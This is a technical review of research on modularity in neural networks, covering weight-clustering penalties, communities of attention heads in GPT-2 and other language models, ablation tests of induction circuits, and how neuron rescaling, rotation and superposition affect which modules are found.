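Even the ordinary model's success is hard to interpret. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the rest of the model keeps working when most of that layer is switched off. If a prediction doesn't need the layer at all, an arbitrary quarter of it may look sufficient. Switching off all four clusters would identify those predictions. In the other language model experiments, separated and ordinary models behaved almost the same, though the separated clusters did very slightly worse.

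One likely reason the clusters don't specialize is that the penalty separates them only inside the chosen matrices. In the CIFAR-10 network, the matrix before the clustered layer has 262,144 weights and can send any image feature to any cluster, and the output layer can combine all the clusters' results. In GPT-2, the attention heads can also mix information between the penalized layers. Each cluster can therefore receive information about every class and contribute to every answer, and the penalty does not push it to specialize in one.

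Rossigneux and Haroun instead make groups of neurons compete for inputs. Their method leaves the weights unconstrained, divides a layer into groups, and keeps only the group that responds most strongly to each image. One part of training, which uses no class labels, rewards a confident choice of group for each image and roughly equal use of the groups over many images. On ImageNet-100, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and classes from the same broad category used the same group about three times as often as they would by chance.

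The objective guaranteed that the groups would divide up the images, but not that the division would follow categories such as dogs and vehicles. When the researchers kept all the groups active during training and selected a single group only at test time, the groups still became associated with classes but depended on each other to work.

### Smaller circuits without specialization

Separation might still make a network easier to understand. Golechha and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each class by repeatedly deleting connections that didn't contribute to recognizing it. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the separated one. On MNIST, the difference ranged from 8% to 68% across the ten digits.

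The researchers argue that the circuits aren't smaller just because the penalty removed weights. They count 1,024 connections between clusters, only 0.37% of the network's 271,424 parameters. But the circuits are also small. In their CIFAR-10 chart, they contain at most about 1% of the network, or 2,700 parameters. If an ordinary circuit had 2,000 parameters and the separated one had 1,240, removing 760 connections between clusters would explain the whole difference. The count of 1,024 also looks too low, since a 64-by-64 layer split into four clusters has 3,072 connections between clusters and 1,024 within them.

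A better control would be to delete 3,072 randomly chosen weights from the same layer of an ordinary network, train that network, and measure its circuits. If they shrank as much, the benefit would come from having fewer connections rather than from the clusters.

Golechha and colleagues also offer two mathematical arguments. The first concerns neurons that output zero when their summed input is negative. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and as long as none switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input. A layer of 64 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, about 18 billion billion. Four separate clusters of 16 neurons have up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns each, or 262,144 in total.

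That total is correct when each cluster is studied by itself. But the layer as a whole can still combine any pattern in one cluster with any pattern in the others, which again gives 65,536⁴ = 2⁶⁴ combinations. Splitting the layer simplifies the analysis only for questions about the network that can be answered from one cluster.

The second argument is that a split layer can represent far fewer features. The number of nearly independent directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so four small clusters would have far fewer directions in total than one large layer. This assumes that each feature stays within one cluster. But a separated matrix can still produce activity in every direction of the full layer, and later layers can read a feature spread across all four clusters.

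Both arguments therefore depend on some specialization. If every cluster contributes a little to recognizing a deer, an analyst has to understand all four clusters and how the next layer combines them. Separation helps more with narrower questions, such as whether one neuron directly influences another, because most pairs of neurons in adjacent layers no longer have a strong connection.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail, and that future work should detect a network's subtasks automatically rather than specify them in advance. Shi and colleagues, whose L1 penalty has no predefined boundaries, came closer to finding useful parts by starting with functions. They extracted small subnetworks for particular tasks, then recombined them without retraining, through different pathways, to reproduce a more complex computation the network had learned.

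## Communities of attention heads in language models

Golechha and colleagues worked mostly with layers of neurons. A language model's attention heads are in some ways easier to study. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads, and researchers already know what some of the heads do. They can therefore check a partition of the heads against this knowledge, which is not used by the algorithm, as Blondel and colleagues checked their communities of Belgian phone customers against the customers' languages.

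Two sets of heads in GPT-2 small are useful for studying communities of attention heads. The first is the induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada", they make the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". The second is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, 26 heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues traced by hand in 2023. It completes sentences like "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to" with "Ann".

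Attention heads pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so researchers have to construct the edges of a graph between them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) computes the edges from the weights alone, while *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) groups heads that are active at the same time.

### The coupling coefficient

An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from this and earlier positions to determine how much weight to give each position. It then combines the values from those positions according to the weights and writes the result to the residual stream. An earlier head can influence a later one by changing the later head's queries, keys or values, so each pair has three possible channels.

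Induction depends on the key channel. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, marks each position with the token (a word or piece of a word) just before it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and the model later reaches a second "Ada", an induction head attends to the position marked "Ada", which holds "Lovelace", and copies that token.

Wang scores each channel with a coupling coefficient, which extends a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021:

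C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

The earlier head writes through the matrix W, the later head reads through the matrix R, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes, and 1 only if the earlier head writes a single direction and the later head reads only that direction.

In between, C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines of the angles between each direction the writer uses and each direction the reader uses. The weight for each pair depends on how strongly the writer writes in its direction and how strongly the reader reads from the other. For example, if a writer spreads its output evenly over 64 directions, the most a GPT-2 head can use, and a reader reads evenly from the same 64, then each of the writer's directions matches one of the reader's and is perpendicular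 to the other 63, so C² is 1/64.

If the directions were random, C² would average exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the residual stream. The squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and so does any weighted average of them. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so C² for the two heads in the example is 12 times the chance average of 1/768.

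In GPT-2 small's key channel, 55% of pairs of heads couple more strongly than chance by at least two standard deviations, and 34% couple more weakly by as much. In a network with random weights, only about 2% of pairs differ from chance by that much in either direction. Wang also followed two Pythia models through training and found that strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, while most of the unusually weak ones developed later.

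### Choosing the edges

The chance level is a poor threshold for edges, because nearly half of all candidates in GPT-2 small exceed it by two standard deviations. Wang instead compares each candidate with others of its own kind, meaning those that use the same channel and have the same number of layers between the two heads. The steps are:

1. Find the median C of the group and a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect.
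2. Express each candidate's C as a number of spreads above the median.
3. Convert that number to a p-value, assuming that ordinary pairs follow a bell curve.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest p-values, using a standard procedure (Benjamini–Hochberg) meant to hold the expected share of false edges to 5%.

This keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. A "false" edge is a pair that looks exceptional only by luck, so the 5% limit does not mean that 95% of the edges carry useful information. Using an ordinary mean and standard deviation would remove 61% of the edges. Wang argues that this would be a mistake, because the strong couplings inflate the standard deviation, which is supposed to describe ordinary pairs.

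Each pair is compared only with others at the same distance. Of the pairs one layer apart, 6.4% have an edge in at least one channel, compared with 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart. Wang takes the difference as evidence of long-range communication. It means that distant pairs stand out from other distant pairs more often, but they need not couple more strongly than neighbors do.

The edges also represent only possible communication. Two heads can have well-matched weights and still exchange little information on real text.

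### GPT-2's five communities

To find communities, Wang ignores the direction of the edges and joins two heads with a link of strength 1, 2 or 3, depending on how many channels qualified. The resulting graph is connected and has 717 links among 133 of the model's 144 heads. The Louvain method divides it into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the communities do not simply match the layers.

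The partition has a modularity (Q) of 0.283. Wang does not compare this with a null model, and the omission matters. A common approximation for the highest Q in a random graph with N nodes, where each pair has an edge with probability p, is

Q ≈ 0.97 · √((1 − p) / (pN))

For 133 nodes and 717 links, p is 0.082 and the formula gives 0.28. A graph with no communities would therefore be expected to score about as well as GPT-2's heads, so Q alone gives no reason to believe these communities are real. The approximation ignores the layers, the strengths of the links and the fact that some heads have many more links than others, so it can't replace partitioning rewired copies of the graph.

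Their stability is somewhat better evidence. Wang ran the Louvain method with nine other random seeds and compared each result with the first using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often two partitions agree about whether a pair of heads belongs together, corrected so that unrelated partitions average 0 and identical ones score 1. The mean index was 0.84 and the lowest was 0.67. Random graphs usually have many different partitions with nearly equal scores, so repeated runs on them should agree less. But Good and colleagues found that Louvain runs can agree with each other more than the full range of high-scoring partitions does.

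The location of the induction heads is stronger evidence. All five heads that Wang identified by their behavior were in the same community in every run. Randomly shuffling the community labels among the 133 heads would produce this result about 0.2% of the time. The previous-token head that couples most strongly to the keys of all five was also in that community. Two of the three heads that copy the name in the IOI circuit were in it too, but the third was never in it.

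### Freezing a community

Wang then tested whether the 30-head community with the induction heads is responsible for copying. Each test prompt had a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block again. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict them only in the second block, by copying from the first. Wang therefore measured copying as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The intact model's loss was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second.

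Wang switched off a head by replacing the information it had collected with its average value. The head then no longer responds to the text, but it still writes a constant to the residual stream, and later layers may depend on that constant. Wang compared each set of frozen heads with five random control sets that matched its number of heads in each layer.

| Heads frozen | Copying lost | Added loss on ordinary text | Copying lost with random sets, median | Copying lost with random sets, highest |
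|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five known induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| The previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 0.21 | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| All 25 apart from the known five | 72.9% | 0.31 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 0.51 | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Freezing the whole community almost abolished copying. The loss on the second block rose to 11.76, nearly as high as on the first.

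Freezing all 25 heads outside the known five removes 72.9% of copying, even though the induction heads themselves are intact. The previous-token head has little effect alone, and freezing the other 24 does no more damage than freezing some random sets of the same size. Several heads can probably supply the information that induction heads need, so that copying fails only when most of them are frozen. A search that switches off one head at a time would miss these heads.

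Finding communities may not have been necessary. One could instead rank all heads by how strongly they couple to the induction heads, and freeze the top 25. In a similar experiment that required no partition, Wang froze the 1,000 neurons with the strongest couplings to the induction heads. This removed 19.5% of copying, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Repeating the experiment with heads would test whether the community's boundary contains information beyond the individual couplings.

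The community also does more than copy random tokens. Freezing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 40%. Some increase is expected because induction also helps with ordinary text and the community contains a fifth of the model's heads. But Wang doesn't report how freezing the random sets affected loss on ordinary text, so the table can't show whether freezing the community removed a specific ability or damaged the model generally.

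Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and did not freeze the other four. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one community contains most of the mechanism for induction, but not the claim that communities in general have separate functions. Testing the general claim would require freezing each of the five communities in turn and measuring several abilities, to look for the double dissociations that Csordás and colleagues found with masks.

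### The same test on other models

Wang repeated the test on five more models, and in each one freezing the community removed at least 86% of copying. Some of these results are much more convincing than others when compared with random sets of heads. One kind of random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the community, while the other matches only its total size and excludes the community's heads.

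| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
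| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result replicates best in GPT-2 medium, where the community contains an eighth of the heads. Random sets of heads have almost no effect on copying. The five heads that most clearly behave like induction heads account for only 4.7% of copying, so the rest of the community can evidently copy without them.

In GPT-2 large, freezing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, which cut the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 120, so the model lost much more than its ability to copy. Freezing almost any 32 heads in GPT-Neo removes most of its copying ability, and Wang treats this result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

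The Pythia-2.8B result is hard to classify. The community is so large that the layer-matched sets had to take half their heads from it, which explains why freezing them did so much damage. Freezing the same-size sets, each made up of 443 of the 581 heads outside the community, barely affected copying. The community therefore contains what the model needs for copying, but with 43% of the model's heads, it is hardly a module. It may be this large partly because the selection rule keeps twice as large a share of the candidate edges in this model as in GPT-2 small.

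### Grouping heads by activity

Li and colleagues borrow their method from neuroscience, where researchers map brain networks by finding regions whose activity rises and falls together. They define a head's activity at each token as the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, and correlate these lengths across a large sample of text. Their preferred version first removes the part of each head's activity that is predictable from the size of the residual stream, because all heads read from the stream and would otherwise seem to work together. They set negative correlations to zero and run the Louvain method on the rest.

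The first test was whether the communities matched a structure that engineers had built into the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. The heads in each layer form eight groups of four, and the heads in each group share the same keys and values. The graph contained no information about these groups. The measure of success was purity, the share of a group's heads that belong to that group's most common community, averaged over all the groups.

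The purity was 0.795, compared with 0.685 when the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer. On average, about 3.2 of the four heads in a group were together, compared with 2.7 by chance. The difference is about 16 standard deviations, but only about half a head per group. It shows that the method can detect real structure, but not that training produces that structure, since heads that share keys and values would probably have correlated activity even in an untrained model.

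The second test used GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, whose 26 heads fall into seven classes by role. The table compares the communities with these classes, for both the preferred version of the activity measure and the simpler version without the correction.

| Communities | NMI with the IOI classes | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple activity correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Corrected activity correlations | 0.37 | 0.81 |
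| Same communities, class labels shuffled | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Model with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Shuffled labels are a fairer baseline than the model with random weights, because NMI depends on the number and sizes of the communities, and shuffling the labels leaves the trained model's communities unchanged. The trained model's NMI is clearly higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, with p-values of 0.006 or less, so heads with the same role tend to be active together.

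The depth of the heads may explain some of the match between communities and classes. Li and colleagues report strong correlations between heads in the same layer, and heads with the same role tend to be at similar depths. For instance, the three heads that copy the name are all in neighboring layers near the end of the model. Communities that only followed the layers would therefore match the classes better than shuffled labels would. Scoring a partition into early, middle and late layers against the same classes would show how much of the match comes from depth alone.

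### How the choice of resolution affects purity

The version of modularity that Li and colleagues use has a resolution setting, γ, like the one in Werner's method for circuits:

Q(γ) = (share inside communities) − γ × (share expected by chance)

With γ = 1, Q(γ) is the ordinary Q. The researchers ran the Louvain method with 16 values of γ between 0.5 and 2 and kept the partition with the highest Q(γ). They chose this rule because it doesn't use the class labels, so it can't favor partitions that match them.

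The rule always favors the lowest setting, however. Raising γ increases the amount subtracted in the formula and leaves the first term unchanged, so every partition's score falls. For the graph of two joined triangles, the natural split scores 0.607 with γ = 0.5, 0.357 with γ = 1, and −0.143 with γ = 2. The best partition at any higher setting would score better at 0.5, so the highest score in the sweep always occurs at 0.5. Comparing these scores therefore cannot identify which resolution suits the graph. If the sweep had started at zero, the rule would have chosen zero, where putting every head in one community gets a perfect score of 1.

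A low setting produces large communities, which raise purity. With a single community, every group would be intact and purity would be 1, but the partition would contain no information. The Llama result suggests a similar effect to a lesser degree. If each layer's 32 heads were split evenly between two communities at random, a group of four would have an average purity of 0.675, close to the 0.685 that the researchers got by shuffling. So a typical layer probably had only a few large communities, which could hardly have separated eight groups from one another, even if they kept each group together.

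The shuffled baseline has the same advantage, so the comparison between 0.795 and 0.685 is still valid. But purity doesn't measure whether the method would recover each group as a separate community. NMI is more useful for this because it penalizes a partition that lumps classes together. It can be too harsh, though, because a partition with very few communities can't score well. If seven classes were equally common, two equal communities could reach an NMI of at most 0.52.

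The researchers may not have applied the rule as they describe it. They report a modularity of 0.176 for GPT-2 small, but with γ = 0.5, even a single community scores 0.5. They may have chosen the partition at γ = 0.5 and then reported its ordinary modularity. Or their program may have compared ordinary modularity throughout, and so would not necessarily have chosen the lowest γ. Publishing the number of communities and the results at every γ would resolve this.

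### Weights and activity give different links

Li and colleagues also measured links between heads from the weights, using the same three channels as Wang. Overall, heads with stronger links in the weights did not have more strongly correlated activity. The correlation between the two measures was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160m and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The correlation was stronger in some layers, reaching 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small and 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160m. But even a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and these two models had opposite patterns although they have the same number of layers and heads.

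The measures may account for some of the mismatch. Unlike Wang, Li and colleagues do not divide by the sizes of the two matrices, so a head with large weights seems to have strong links to everything. Their activity measure also records how much a head writes but not in which direction, so it would not detect an earlier head that completely changed what a later one writes without changing the vector's length.

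For neurons, the strongest links predict activity. Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small in which one writes almost directly to the other, with a cosine of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. They make up only about three in every million pairs, so the overall relationship could still be very weak.

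Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons in image classifiers by what activates them gave different groups from grouping them by what they affect. Something similar may be true of attention heads. Both papers partitioned the heads of GPT-2 small, so their communities would be easy to compare, but neither reports a comparison.

### Testing activity communities by ablation

Li and colleagues describe their method as a source of hypotheses, and they did not switch off any communities. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested some of these hypotheses with a related method on three models with about a billion active parameters. For each passage, Xu recorded whether a head focused on a single position more sharply than it usually does. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how closely each pair of heads changes together after accounting for all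 the others, and grouped the heads with spectral clustering.

For each test, Xu picked one community, set its heads' output to zero, and did the same with five random sets containing the same number of heads. The "repeated text" in the table is artificial text meant to test induction.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Average for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated text | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
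| Pythia 1B, repeated text | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

The first four communities meet Xu's criteria, though the second does so weakly. The tests on repeated text are not very informative because the models could barely do the task. The intact OLMo 1B predicted only 1% of the tokens correctly, so there was little ability to attribute to the community.

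On natural text, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B reduced its accuracy from 28% to 10%, and removing nine from Pythia 1B reduced it from 28% to 21%. The ten heads are all in OLMo's first two layers, and the nine are in Pythia's first four, but the stated procedure draws the random sets from the whole model. Damage to an early layer affects every later layer, so removing any ten heads from the first two layers might do unusual harm. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, like Wang's, would control for this.

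Clustering failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of the 64 groups of neurons, called experts, in each layer. Clustering the heads on all the natural text at once found nothing that matched their known types. Xu then sorted the passages by their route through the experts and clustered the heads separately for each kind of passage. For one kind, the communities matched the known types about three standard deviations better than when the passages were sorted at random. Yet removing a community found this way improved the model's predictions, so heads can be active together more than chance would explain without doing anything useful as a group.

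Xu's communities also changed with the text. For the same model, the communities found from repeated text and from natural text had an NMI between 0.10 and 0.42. A community based on activity therefore describes how a model processes particular text, while one based on weights does not depend on the input. The search was also not fully unsupervised, because Xu used labels of what each head attends to when choosing the number of clusters and the community to test.

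Details of the ablation can matter as much as the choice of heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared a naive way of switching off heads in GPT-2 small with a corrected one, which acts before the layer's output matrix combines the heads. On a copying task, the two methods' estimates of each head's importance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. Both Wang and Xu intervene at the correct point, but they use only five random sets of heads per test, while Huang uses 1,000. With five sets, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6, even if a community does more damage than all of them.

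### Communities of other parts

Some researchers have looked for communities among other parts of language models. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) links blocks of a model's weights to datasets and to the cognitive skills those datasets require. It reports that the communities have distinctive mixtures of skills but are less sharply specialized than some brain regions.

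In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) grouped the individual coordinates of the residual stream by their correlations and measured how well these communities account for what each layer does to small changes in its input. The communities did better than random groups of the same sizes in all 32 layers of OLMo 3 7B, even before any training. This advantage was larger in the untrained model than in any other they tested, so finding it in the trained model is not enough to show that the model learned these communities.

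Training changed which coordinates matter. In most layers of the fully trained model, coordinates connected to many communities influenced the layer's output more than those connected to only one. This difference was significant in none of the 32 layers before training, 14 partway through and 24 at the end. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activity graphs include an untrained model whenever possible.

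Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, studied a small group of neurons in a language model's last neuron layer that have an unusually large influence when the model predicts rare words. For each of two models, Liu built a graph of the correlations among these neurons and ran the Louvain method on it. In Pythia-410M, modularity Q was 0.03 to 0.05, compared with 0.04 for random neurons. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.07 to 0.11, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. Liu concludes that the neurons are spread through the layer rather than forming modules.

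The test can't support that conclusion, because the graph contains only the neurons in question. A low Q means they don't divide into separate communities among themselves. If they all belonged to one tight module, every pair would be strongly correlated, and Q would be close to zero, as it is for a complete graph. A single module would therefore give the same low score as no module. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the correlations among these neurons with their correlations to the rest of the layer.

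## How the choice of coordinates changes the modules found

In most of the graphs so far, the nodes were a network's neurons, channels or attention heads. But a network can often compute the same function with different weights, and it may spread one computation over combinations of many neurons. So when partitioning finds no modules, the network may have none, or it may have modules that would appear only with a different choice of nodes.

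### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU neuron outputs its summed input if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change.

The example network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs. Input x₁ feeds neuron h₁, which feeds both outputs, y₁ and y₂. Input x₂ feeds h₂, which feeds only y₂. All five weights are 1 and there are no biases. The table shows how rescaling h₁ changes the n-cut (the share of each cluster's edge strength that leaves the cluster, summed over the clusters).

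| c | n-cut of x₁h₁y₁ / x₂h₂y₂ | Best two-way split | n-cut of best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | x₁h₁y₁ / x₂h₂y₂ | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.029 | x₁h₁y₁ / x₂h₂y₂ | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 1.045 | x₁h₁y₁y₂ / x₂h₂ | 0.358 |

All three networks give the same outputs for every input. With c = 10, the only edge between the two groups shrinks to 0.1, so the network looks almost perfectly modular. With c = 0.1, that edge grows to 10, and the best split puts y₂ in the other group. Comparing the network with shuffled copies doesn't remove this dependence on c, because rescaling also changes the weights being shuffled.

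Filan and colleagues guarded against such rescaling only in their experiments with the eigenvalue penalty. After each training step, they scaled every hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias so that their squares added up to 2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. Their main measurements use the trained weights without this scaling.

Normalizing gives the three networks in the table the same graph, but the n-cut of the natural split still depends on the normalization rule. It is 0.286 when each neuron's incoming weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 2, and 0.391 when the outgoing weights are scaled that way instead.

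In the convolutional networks with batch normalization, the graph construction removes part of the ambiguity. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by c also multiplies the standard deviation of its output by c, so the researchers cancel c by dividing the weights by that standard deviation. Some ambiguity remains because the learned scaling factor that follows can still grow while the next layer's weights shrink.

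Nothing in ordinary training specifically favors the scales that give the lowest n-cut. An L2 penalty discourages extreme scales, because the sum of squared weights is lowest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. The problem is therefore most serious when training directly rewards a low n-cut, or when researchers compare networks whose training methods lead to different scales.

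### Rotating a hidden layer

Rotating the coordinates can hide modules completely. Suppose a network has two channels, x₁ → h₁ → y₁ and x₂ → h₂ → y₂. All four weights are 1, and the neurons are linear, passing on their input unchanged. The channels share no edges, so separating them gives an n-cut of 0 and a modularity Q of 0.5.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, replacing its two neurons with

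h₁′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

If the output weights apply the reverse rotation, the network still outputs x₁ and x₂. But each hidden neuron now connects to both inputs and both outputs, and all eight edges have strength 0.71. Half the edge strength in each of the original groups leads to the other group, so the n-cut rises from 0 to 1 and Q falls from 0.5 to 0. No two-way split of the rotated graph has an n-cut below 1. Shuffled copies of the network would have the same graph, since all the edges have equal strength.

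A layer allows such rotations only if nothing acts on its coordinates one at a time. Linear hidden layers allow them, and so does a transformer's residual stream, apart from some details of how the model normalizes it, because the matrices that read from and write to the stream can absorb the rotation. The values inside an attention head can also be rotated, as can the queries and keys in models like GPT-2, which doesn't encode position by rotating them. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect Wang's communities of attention heads, because the coupling coefficient stays the same, but it could change communities of individual stream coordinates, like those of Fernando and Guitchounts.

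Rotating a layer of ReLU neurons can change the network's outputs. Given the inputs 1 and −1, a ReLU version of the two-channel network outputs 1 and 0. After the rotation, h₁′ receives 0 and h₂′ receives −1.41, so both neurons and both network outputs are 0. In general, the only coordinate changes that preserve the outputs of a ReLU network are reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. With tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, the only such changes are reordering neurons and flipping their signs.

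Individual neurons are a less arbitrary choice of node in ReLU and tanh layers than in linear ones. But a neuron can still belong to more than one module, because two independent computations can run in the same layer along directions that each involve most of its neurons.

### More features than neurons

A rotation gives a layer new coordinates, but no more than the layer has neurons. Researchers suspect that networks often represent more features (properties of the input, such as whether a text is in French) than a layer has neurons, which is called superposition. This can work because a high-dimensional space has many nearly perpendicular directions, and because most features are absent from most inputs, so they rarely interfere with each other.

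For example, suppose a network sends three unrelated signals through two coordinates, along directions 120 degrees apart. Each signal has one writer, which adds to the coordinates along the signal's direction, and one ReLU reader, which reads along the same direction. A writer's connection to its own reader has strength 1, and its connection to each of the other two readers has strength −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. If only one signal is active at a time, the other readers receive a negative input and output zero, so the three signals never affect each other.

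A weight graph of the writers and readers would still contain the six unwanted edges. Grouping each writer with its own reader gives an n-cut of 1.5, compared with 0 if the channels were separate and 2 if the edges were unrelated to the groups. The graph looks poorly separated even though, on the inputs the network receives, the computations are independent.

With more dimensions, typical overlaps are smaller, but there are many more pairs. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.06, but among all pairs of 4,096 writers and 4,096 readers, the largest cosine would be about 0.33 by chance.

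### Strong connections that do nothing useful

Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) looks for such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers replaced its neuron layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate it using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied the matrices along each path to get the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other feature and possible next token. These products are called virtual weights, and the model has about 331 million of them.

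For example, the model receives the word ACETYLCHOLINE in pieces, and after "IN" it correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh this connection, so it makes predictions only slightly worse. The researchers call such irrelevant or harmful connections interference weights.

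A virtual weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For "IN", a weight's strength was only weakly related to its helpfulness, and the weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective ones.

Large weights can also cancel each other out. The largest positive direct weights into one feature, which detects line breaks in code, came from positions in the text. Position information also reached this feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the sum of the two contributions was nearly constant. Both paths would still have strong edges in a weight graph.

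Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights from weakest to strongest raised the loss far more. When building a graph from virtual weights, it is therefore better to choose connections by their effect on the predictions than by their strength. Wang's links between attention heads also come from products of matrices through the residual stream, so some of them could be interference. However, unusually strong coupling between whole heads may be better evidence of a real connection than a single virtual weight.

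Deleting interference still left a complex graph. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, which suggests that a graph of every helpful connection would have well over 100 million edges. The researchers think a better set of coordinates would solve this, because the same model can be dense in one set and sparse in another.

### Modules that cut across neurons

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether networks that seem to lack modules have them in other coordinates. They take a layer's activity, a list of D numbers, and multiply it by a D-by-D matrix to get D new coordinates. They assign one block of coordinates to function A, another to function B, and the rest to neither. The matrix can come from one of three families:

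- **Permutation.** The matrix only reorders the neurons, so each function gets its own set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal.** The matrix can rotate the activity, so each function gets a set of perpendicular directions that may involve every neuron.
- **Invertible.** The matrix can be any reversible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. The directions for the two functions no longer have to be perpendicular.

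Each family contains the one before it. To choose the matrix, the researchers train it together with two linear readouts, one that must perform task A using only the first block and one that must perform task B using only the second. They then run the original network on new trials. At every time step, they convert its activity to the new coordinates, set one block to zero, convert back, and let the network continue.

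The rotated two-channel network shows why this can work. Switching off either h₁′ or h₂′ damages both outputs, but removing the combination of h₁′ and h₂′ that gives the old h₁ direction damages only the first output.

Saha and colleagues summarize the ablations in a double-dissociation score. Each of the two ablations causes an intended loss of accuracy on its own task and a collateral loss on the other:

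score = (smaller intended loss) − (larger collateral loss), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose removing block A lowers performance by 40 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing block B lowers it by 30 on task B and 6 on task A. The score is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. The score is high only if both blocks are selective.

The main test used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, which feed back into each other. The networks were trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers compared networks of tanh neurons with networks of softplus neurons, whose output, like that of ReLU neurons, keeps rising with their input.

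| How the coordinates were chosen | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a trained search for a better assignment of neurons reached only 0.08. A rotation separates the two tasks fairly well, but someone who switched off groups of neurons would have concluded that the network had no modules for them. Qian and colleagues found that networks of saturating neurons, such as tanh, became less modular. They may have missed some modules, because their measure compares the incoming weights of individual neurons and would not detect modules that don't line up with individual neurons.

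The softplus score is slightly lower for a general linear map than for a rotation, even though every rotation is a linear map. Training evidently doesn't always find the map with the best score, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

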